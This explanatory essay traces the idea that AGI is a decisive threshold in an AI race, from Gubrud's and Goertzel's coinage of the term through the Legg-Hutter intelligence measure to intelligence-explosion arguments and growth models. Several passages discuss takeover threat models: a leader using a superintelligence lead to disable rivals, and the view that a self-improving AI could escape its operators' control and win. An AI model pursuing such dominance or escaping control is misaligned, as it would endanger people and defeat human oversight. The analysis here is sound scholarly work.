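# Origins of the view that AGI is a decisive threshold in the AI race

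## What does it mean to call AGI a decisive threshold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, unlike narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of task. Definitions vary, and Scientific American collected several in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The charter of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition, under which AGI matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence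 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

Most current hopes for AGI rest on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training, they can hold a conversation, write software or work through a long task alone. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. Several of these companies name AGI as their goal. DeepSeek hopes to become a "driving force" in developing it, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock-market listing on developing it too.

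The threshold view is the belief that AGI is a single point and that reaching it first decides the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. By the end of that year, a commission that advises the US Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. By September 2026, President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

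Statements like these run together at least five claims:

1. General intelligence is one thing, which a system either has or lacks.
2. Reaching it sets off rapid further progress.
3. Whoever reaches it first gains lasting dominance.
4. Enlarging today's models leads there.
5. Competition in AI is therefore a race to that point.

### How the claims fit together

Aschenbrenner argues that dominance will go to whoever has superintelligence, not to whoever has a machine about as able as a good engineer. AGI is the decisive point only if superintelligence follows soon after it, and the usual reason for expecting this is that AGI could do AI research itself. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Once AI does most of the research, the number and skill of human researchers no longer limit the pace, each system helps build a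 better one, and the leader's advantage grows.

A small lead might then matter a great deal. Suppose that a follower traces the leader's path exactly six months behind. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. But the follower is still only six months behind, so for dominance to last, the leader must either keep lengthening the delay or use its advantage while it lasts. Amadori and colleagues describe a leader using that advantage to stop every rival AI programme by threat or by force.

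To be a race, the competition must also have a finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no GDP race, because a country can always have more GDP and no particular amount counts as having won. Winning the AI race would mean gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why two rivals who believed in such a prize would both race for it. In their example, each side gets 3 units of benefit if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is therefore better whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, yet both sides would rather hold back together than race together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use them to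 reconstruct a view that they go on to reject.

Whether anybody *ought* to race is a separate question from all five claims. In 2025, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published a detailed scenario in which they predicted that the United States and China would race to AGI, but they did not recommend that they do so.

### Holding some of the claims without the others

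Aschenbrenner comes close to holding the full set. Many people who talk about AGI hold only part of it, and they hold different parts.

Some people who expect AGI to set off an explosion of progress fear that nobody will win the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer in the study of AI as a threat to human survival, has argued that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could determine most of what happens afterwards. On this view, coming first matters enormously, but the AI itself would win and the country that built it would lose along with everyone else. Amadori and colleagues call this the extinction doctrine, and use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that a country or company would win. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether the people who operate a superintelligence could keep it under control.

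It is also possible to believe that advanced AI could be decisive while doubting that rival states are racing to build it. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the prospect that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it. They worry that an American rush to build it would provoke the race it was meant to win. A diplomat who thinks this way would agree with most of what Aschenbrenner expects from the technology but disagree with him about what China is doing.

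Other researchers think general intelligence is a real goal but that language models are the wrong way to reach it. François Chollet, a prominent deep-learning researcher, argued for years that scaling up deep learning (the family of methods behind today's models) would keep bringing gains but would not produce intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that talk of being on a trajectory to AGI made him roll his eyes. Neither position is an argument against a later intelligence explosion from some other kind of system.

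The opposite combination, belief in scaling without a sharp threshold, is quite common inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped to document scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he illustrated them with made-up figures: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. No point on such a curve marks where general intelligence begins. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people would probably not even agree on the year it arrived.

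Self-improvement can also begin before AI reaches any threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the feedback began without anyone having to settle whether AGI had arrived. He responded by asking for a slower pace, on terms that would preserve the American lead.

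*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent. It concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would still have to turn the capability into wealth, power and influence by finding valuable tasks that AGI can do at lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail.

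People can describe AI development as a race without referring to AGI. In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the words "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* pairs the advertisement with a similar warning from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that the greatest single risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Wang also co-wrote a strategy paper on superintelligence that year, but a person could agree with his headline out of concern for exports, chip factories or ordinary military strength, without believing that the race has a particular finish line.

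Some people reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Someone who agrees with Gopnik can still expect AI to become very powerful, but cannot expect a day on which it becomes general.

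### Strong and weak forms

Two people may also accept much stronger or weaker versions of the same claim. One may think of general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and the other as a broad region on a scale. The rapid progress that follows could take days or years. Enlarging models might be enough to sustain that progress, or new ideas might be needed from time to time. Amodei holds something like the second view. He describes how, in 2024, companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on top of the older method of feeding it more text.

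The claim about dominance varies most, and the policy argument depends on it most. Aschenbrenner makes the strong form of the claim in *Situational Awareness*. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with what he estimates was a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into that time, and that it would probably be enough to disable an opponent's nuclear forces before they could fire. If self-improvement is fast, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently.

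Amodei relied on the same mechanism in January 2025, but with much less confidence. He argued that if export controls kept China from getting millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He thought it was unclear whether this would last, but because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage".

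In the weak form of this view, arriving first gives a useful head start. Much of Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reads this way. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities, which it calls enormously advantageous. It also objects to the word "race" because it gives a false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. Intelligence matters most, but China could make up for somewhat weaker models by putting them to use faster and more widely.

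The paper makes a stronger claim elsewhere. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to compound into better algorithms, and then into "a durable lead in AI itself", which is nearly the same as what Amodei had called a possibility sixteen months earlier. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the newsletter ChinAI compared the company's policy writing to religious dogma because of its certainty.

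The weak and strong forms of this view have different consequences for whoever comes second. On the weak form, the runner-up loses business and bargaining power but may catch up later. On the strong form, the runner-up can never catch up, so a country that spends a few months on safety testing could lose its independence. Aschenbrenner drew a slightly different lesson. He wanted a long lead partly so that the leader could spend some of it on safety, and thought that a two-month lead would leave no margin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count the weak form as a belief in an AGI race, since losing such a contest would involve little of the horror that makes people want to race.

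The main alternative to the threshold view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy and brings benefits as firms and governments reorganise their work around it. On this view, no single date of invention decides much, and the benefits go to those who use the technology well, who may not be its inventors. Someone who makes this comparison can still talk of winning and losing. Andreessen ranked AI alongside electricity and microchips in the same essay in which he warned of Chinese dominance.

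## Where did the term AGI come from?

The founders of AI research already wanted machines that could think as broadly as people do, and they called this goal simply "artificial intelligence". The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that John McCarthy coined the name in a 1955 grant proposal he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer project at Dartmouth College. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes their conjecture that intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

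Herbert Simon, another pioneer and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" (cited in Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). He still expected people to keep an economic edge in work on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. The passage is about how people and machines would divide up the work, and it doesn't discuss who would build the machines first.

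The twenty years passed without such machines. Researchers had much more success with programs that did one thing, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes this as a shift to relying on the programmers' intelligence instead of the program's, so that a chess program succeeded through its programmers' ingenuity and could do nothing else. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, complained in *What is AGI?*, an essay reposted in 2020, that most computer scientists who graduated after the mid-1980s knew AI only in this "watered-down" form. As "AI" took on this narrower meaning, people who still had the founders' goal needed another name for it.

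### A warning about an arms race

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Its main subject was molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. But Gubrud thought that advanced AI could create the same dangers without them. He defined artificial general intelligences as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can stand in for a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

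Gubrud argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race. They got tired, made mistakes and sometimes objected. A country could copy artificial minds as fast as it could manufacture them, without twenty years of schooling for each, and once such minds ran the factories, the factories could build more factories. Production would then grow exponentially, and Gubrud reckoned that a rival would fall behind by a factor of about two for every generation of copying it missed. If assemblers copied themselves every fifteen minutes, which he thought possible, a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered sixteen to one. Ordinary automated factories would multiply much more slowly, but the gap would still double with each missed generation.

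Gubrud's paper already contains much of the later case for racing to AGI, including the suggestion that a country with a big enough lead could disarm every rival. But Gubrud did not expect any country to get that lead. He thought that being early would be extremely expensive, so countries that could not afford a crash programme might still arrive soon after the leader, and that nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack for a long time. He did think that fear of a rival's lead would be enough to start the race, and he proposed arms control and, eventually, a shared international security system to prevent it.

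Gubrud also drew the opposite lesson from the 1991 Gulf War to the one Aschenbrenner drew 27 years later. He argued that Iraq had older technology and no allies, so its defeat did not indicate what would happen between rough equals. He expected AI to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", and did not treat human-level AI as a milestone.

The people who made the term "AGI" popular had not read this warning, so they did not take the term from it.

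### A title for a book

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it was too provocative, since a chess program is real AI too, so he emailed friends to ask for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term "AGI"?* and again in Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), where he adds that the phrase lacked "a certain pizazz". He learned of Gubrud's paper only later, when someone pointed him to it, and met Gubrud at an AGI conference in 2009.

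Voss remembers it a little differently. He told Camille Morhardt in an interview for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg had tried out various ideas and chosen the title together. Both accounts can be true if Legg suggested the title and the three then agreed on it. Goertzel's account is more detailed, and he has little reason to invent a version that credits someone else.

Goertzel rejected alternatives such as "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, for practical reasons. It implied that everybody else's work was "weak", and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, psychologists' statistical measure of the tendency for people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Goertzel had doubts about "general", because no real system would be good at everything. He treated generality as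 a matter of degree and proposed a formal definition that kept it separate from how intelligent a system was.

When the book finally appeared in 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name, and "in this book we christen it" AGI. They said it stood apart because it was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Goertzel (2007) also complained of "distressingly little research" on systems that could reflect on themselves and learn creatively.

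Goertzel also wanted the name to attract people and money. He told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals had been to make it easier to "attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality, after persuading him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein failed to raise money from investors and decided that the subject first needed a higher profile. So he and Goertzel organised a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which they paid for themselves, Klein more than Goertzel. There Goertzel found that many AI researchers privately wanted to build AGI but kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and others were held every year afterwards.

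Goertzel kept the conferences open to every approach because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal to particular methods, and he wanted to separate the two. A logician and a neuroscientist could both say they were working on AGI without agreeing at all on how to build it. In his accounts of these years, he describes the obstacles as money and professional embarrassment, and does not mention rival countries.

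Early users of the term also disagreed about what it meant. Gubrud had compared AGI with the human brain. Goertzel's definition, which the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* reproduces, makes no such comparison. It requires a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve a variety of problems, including ones the system did not know about when it was created. A "reasonable degree" does not set a clear threshold. The term spread anyway, and in 2011 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the emerging term for "'real' AI", which was close to the title Goertzel had thought too provocative.

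### One scale for every agent

In December 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had contributed to Goertzel's book, tried to say exactly what general intelligence is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, a dog or a program. They could not simply borrow IQ, because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. Machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude, and the average machine would keep changing. They wanted an absolute measure, and proposed this one:

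$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action, possibly at random.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It answers each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward.
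- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.

An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in every environment. Each environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, where K is its complexity in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They pointed out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example,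 nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

A toy example with two agents and three environments shows how the sum works. In the first environment, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and get a bigger one on the way down. These two environments are Legg and Hutter's own examples, and the third is chess. Agent A is a modest all-round learner, and agent B is a chess program. The complexities and rewards are invented, and the real complexities would be far larger.

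| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Slide | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.55** | **0.1375** |

A's total is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.55, and B's is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.1375. The all-round learner scores four times as high as the chess program, although it cannot play chess at all. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

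If every agent can be placed on a single scale, so can people, and it is natural to ask when machines will pass them. Legg and Hutter listed "direct comparisons between different agents on a single scale" among the strengths of their measure. But their formula doesn't mark the human level, or any other level. If the threshold for general intelligence is set at 0.5, agent A has passed it, but if it is set at 0.6, no agent has. Legg and Hutter also did not know where people would fall on the scale. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning programs, because the human brain is quite specialised for human senses.

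The top of the scale is not much use as a finish line either. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run. It considers every possible environment, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the best expected reward. Because the weights add up to no more than 1, no agent can score more than 1. Agent A, at 0.55, could therefore never become twice as intelligent by this measure, whatever it became able to do. The score also doesn't show whether an agent could design a better successor, which is the ability the threshold view depends on.

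Any influence of the formula on later talk of a race therefore has to be inferred. The formula expressed mathematically the idea that "more intelligent" means the same thing for every system. The threshold view needs that idea, but the formula doesn't supply the threshold itself. Legg and Hutter have since questioned the threshold view in a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which treats machine intelligence as a continuum. According to the report, if progress keeps accelerating, the picture of "a single transformative step change" when human-level AGI arrives could be wrong, and a series of large changes might be more likely.

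### Objections to the measure

Legg and Hutter reported that most people who heard about their work came to accept it, and that perhaps the most common criticism was simply that it was obviously wrong. One of them chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation, but did not get one. Later critics have explained their objections more fully.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that describes something, so K can only be approximated. Legg and Hutter knew this, but argued that a good definition is worth having even when tests of it are imperfect. Legg, by then at DeepMind, which he had co-founded, took up the practical problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

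The weights are a more serious difficulty. In the toy case, A does better with the buttons and the slide, and B does better at chess, so which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights, which in turn depend on the reference machine. If somebody chooses a computer with chess built in, chess could have a complexity of 1 and the alternating buttons a complexity of 4. A's score would then fall to 0.20 and B's would rise to 0.53, making B, the chess program, the more intelligent of the two.

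Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Hutter and Jan Leike later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, without such a restriction, even AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it starts with sufficiently misguided beliefs about which environments are likely.

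Legg has since turned to a different standard. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, he said on a podcast in 2023 that human beings are the most natural reference machine for judging how complex a task is. That is a sensible way to choose the weights, and it also brings in the human level, which the 2007 formula had left out, as a convention adopted for convenience.

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that have less, so a system could perform superbly in nearly every environment and still gain almost nothing in its score. Dominitz and Manski like the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more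 likely than complex ones. They note that machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, but that those reasons concern how much computation is needed and how reliable predictions are, and do not require the world to be simple.

The objection that matters most for the threshold view is that there may be no right weights. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast realists, who think of intelligence as one universal capacity, with pluralists, who think of it as many capacities that no common scale can rank. Legg and Hutter's formula is realist, since adding up scores from different environments assumes that they are comparable. Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction. The same method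 would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better to steer by landmarks. A realist can reply that both animals are solving the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and that one could in principle compare how well they do it. Pluralists answer that the two problems are the same only in the mind of the person comparing them.

If the pluralists are right, there is no single threshold for AI to cross. Alison Gopnik's remark that there is no such thing as general intelligence fits this view. But many researchers find the general notion useful. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and adds François Chollet's emphasis on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with pluralism, which is that if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then nearly every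 surviving species is intelligent and the word stops distinguishing anything.

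## Why was human-level AI expected to set off rapid further progress?

The oldest argument for an explosion of progress is that intelligent machines could design better ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make.

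Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, a condition that later writers often leave out. He had already described an "explosion" of this kind in a 1959 lecture, where he left open whether it would lead to utopia or extermination. But he opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

His argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that took ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy every step of the argument, but progress that slow would not be an explosion. Most of the later debate is about how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build.

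### From doubling times to returns on thinking

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such mental experiments even faster to leave people as far behind as people have left other animals, and to create even more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that no government could prevent it, because automation gave such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Vinge thus connected the explosion to rivalry four years before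 Gubrud warned about an arms race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, put numbers on the idea in a 1996 mailing-list post. He assumed that computing power doubles every two years and that computers as able as human researchers take over the work. After one doubling these computers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, had published the same calculation in 1985, as Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's post at once, saying that computer power is not the same as smartness (Hanson, 1996). In *Singularity* (1998), Yudkowsky agreed that the calculation was only an illustration. He wrote that nothing justified an endless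 series of doublings, and that the calculation left out the possibility that machines would become more intelligent as well as faster.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky made a more general argument, comparing an AI that improves itself to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. Evolution improved brains for millions of years without getting any better at improving them, and scientists have improved their tools with brains that stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky expected this to produce either very little progress or a sudden leap, which he called "FOOM", because a smooth, gradual rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

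Yudkowsky also said that nobody could predict the path of a takeoff mathematically. A reader named Phil asked how anyone could then call a gradual path unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. The analogy holds only if the range of gradual paths is narrow, and he had no measurements to show that it was.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posed this as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k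 is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each improvement needs far more effort than the last. If a million units of thinking buy 6 units of improvement, because returns follow a logarithm, then putting those 6 back in raises the total to only about 6.000003.
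- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI joins the world economy bit by bit and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that world output might come to double every month to every year.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One AI quickly rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and is soon able enough to invent new kinds of hardware too.

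He favoured the explosion, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this summary was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns natural selection acting on brains rather than engineers working on software.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience and reduced it to one formula, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

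$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

In Bostrom's formula, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort going into making it smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make progress by adding effort). At first, people supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, effort rises with intelligence, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). His formula is useful for organising the question but hard to test, because he gave no unit of intelligence and one can always explain slow progress afterwards by saying recalcitrance must have been high.

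### A growth model

Economists have a more precise version. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe research by people, and several recent papers apply it to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} \, R^{\lambda}$$

Here A is AI capability, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

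Suppose first that a fixed number of people do the research, so R stays at 1, and that β is 0.5. Starting from A = 1, capability reaches about 12 after 5 units of time. The percentage growth rate falls throughout, because new ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers doesn't change.

Now suppose that AI does the research. R becomes proportional to A, since better AI means more research effort, and the equation becomes:

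$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} \, A^{\lambda} = A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and the percentage growth rate keeps rising. For example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2. If λ is smaller than β, capability still goes up, but its percentage growth rate falls. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, the exponent is 0.8.

| Time | A with exponent 0.8 | A with exponent 1 | A with exponent 1.2 |
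|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | grows without limit |

The three cases are almost the same at time 0.5 but very different by time 5. Given the usual measurement errors, a company that measured its own progress early on could not tell which case it was in.

The model also specifies how recalcitrance changes with capability, which Bostrom's formula leaves open. In his terms, optimization power is A and recalcitrance is A raised to the power β − λ, so recalcitrance falls as capability rises if λ exceeds β.

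Ord describes the infinity, which nobody takes literally, as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point. He adds that in recent papers A usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. A model of this kind describes a rapidly growing workforce of equally clever researchers, which he calls a "labour explosion". He considers it a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI cleverer.

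### AI research is not the same thing as AGI

In the model, the feedback starts when AI does AI research, and no other ability is needed. A system that could run experiments and design training methods would be enough, even if it could not teach a class or manage a hotel. On some definitions, a system might count as AGI and still not start the feedback. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so a system could outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI, and still be poor at AI research.

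Early writers had little reason to distinguish human-level AI from AI that could do AI research. Good started with a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, which by definition included AI research. Yudkowsky did distinguish them. In *Hard Takeoff*, he expected the real leap to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook as well as its own code. He guessed that this would happen around the time its design approached the human level, but called the intuition behind that guess untrustworthy. AGI then became a convenient name for the moment when the feedback loop of AI improving AI would begin.

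That moment may also be spread over years. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, but people still do the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research goes only ten times faster. Research effort would become proportional to AI capability only as the last human tasks disappeared.

The engineer Eric Drexler took the separation furthest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to automate the tasks of AI development one at a time, with separate systems to prepare data, design models and test them. Better tools would help produce better tools, so AI would improve recursively without any single machine improving itself. The same process would produce what Drexler called comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that together could do anything an AGI could, including developing new services on demand. People could have superintelligent help with engineering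 or medicine without building a general agent with aims of its own.

Critics of Drexler's model argue that customers will want a system that can carry out a long, varied job without a person connecting the pieces, and that companies will build one. Language models are some evidence for this view, since one model can write software, translate and plan experiments. But Drexler's main point doesn't depend on the services being narrow. If AI speeds up AI research step by step across a whole industry, progress could become extremely fast without any one system marking the start.

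### Would one machine outrun everybody else?

Hanson specifically doubted that one group could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long series of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying this. Engelbart had planned since 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an early form of video conferencing, email and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded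 that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great insights, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of makers and users.

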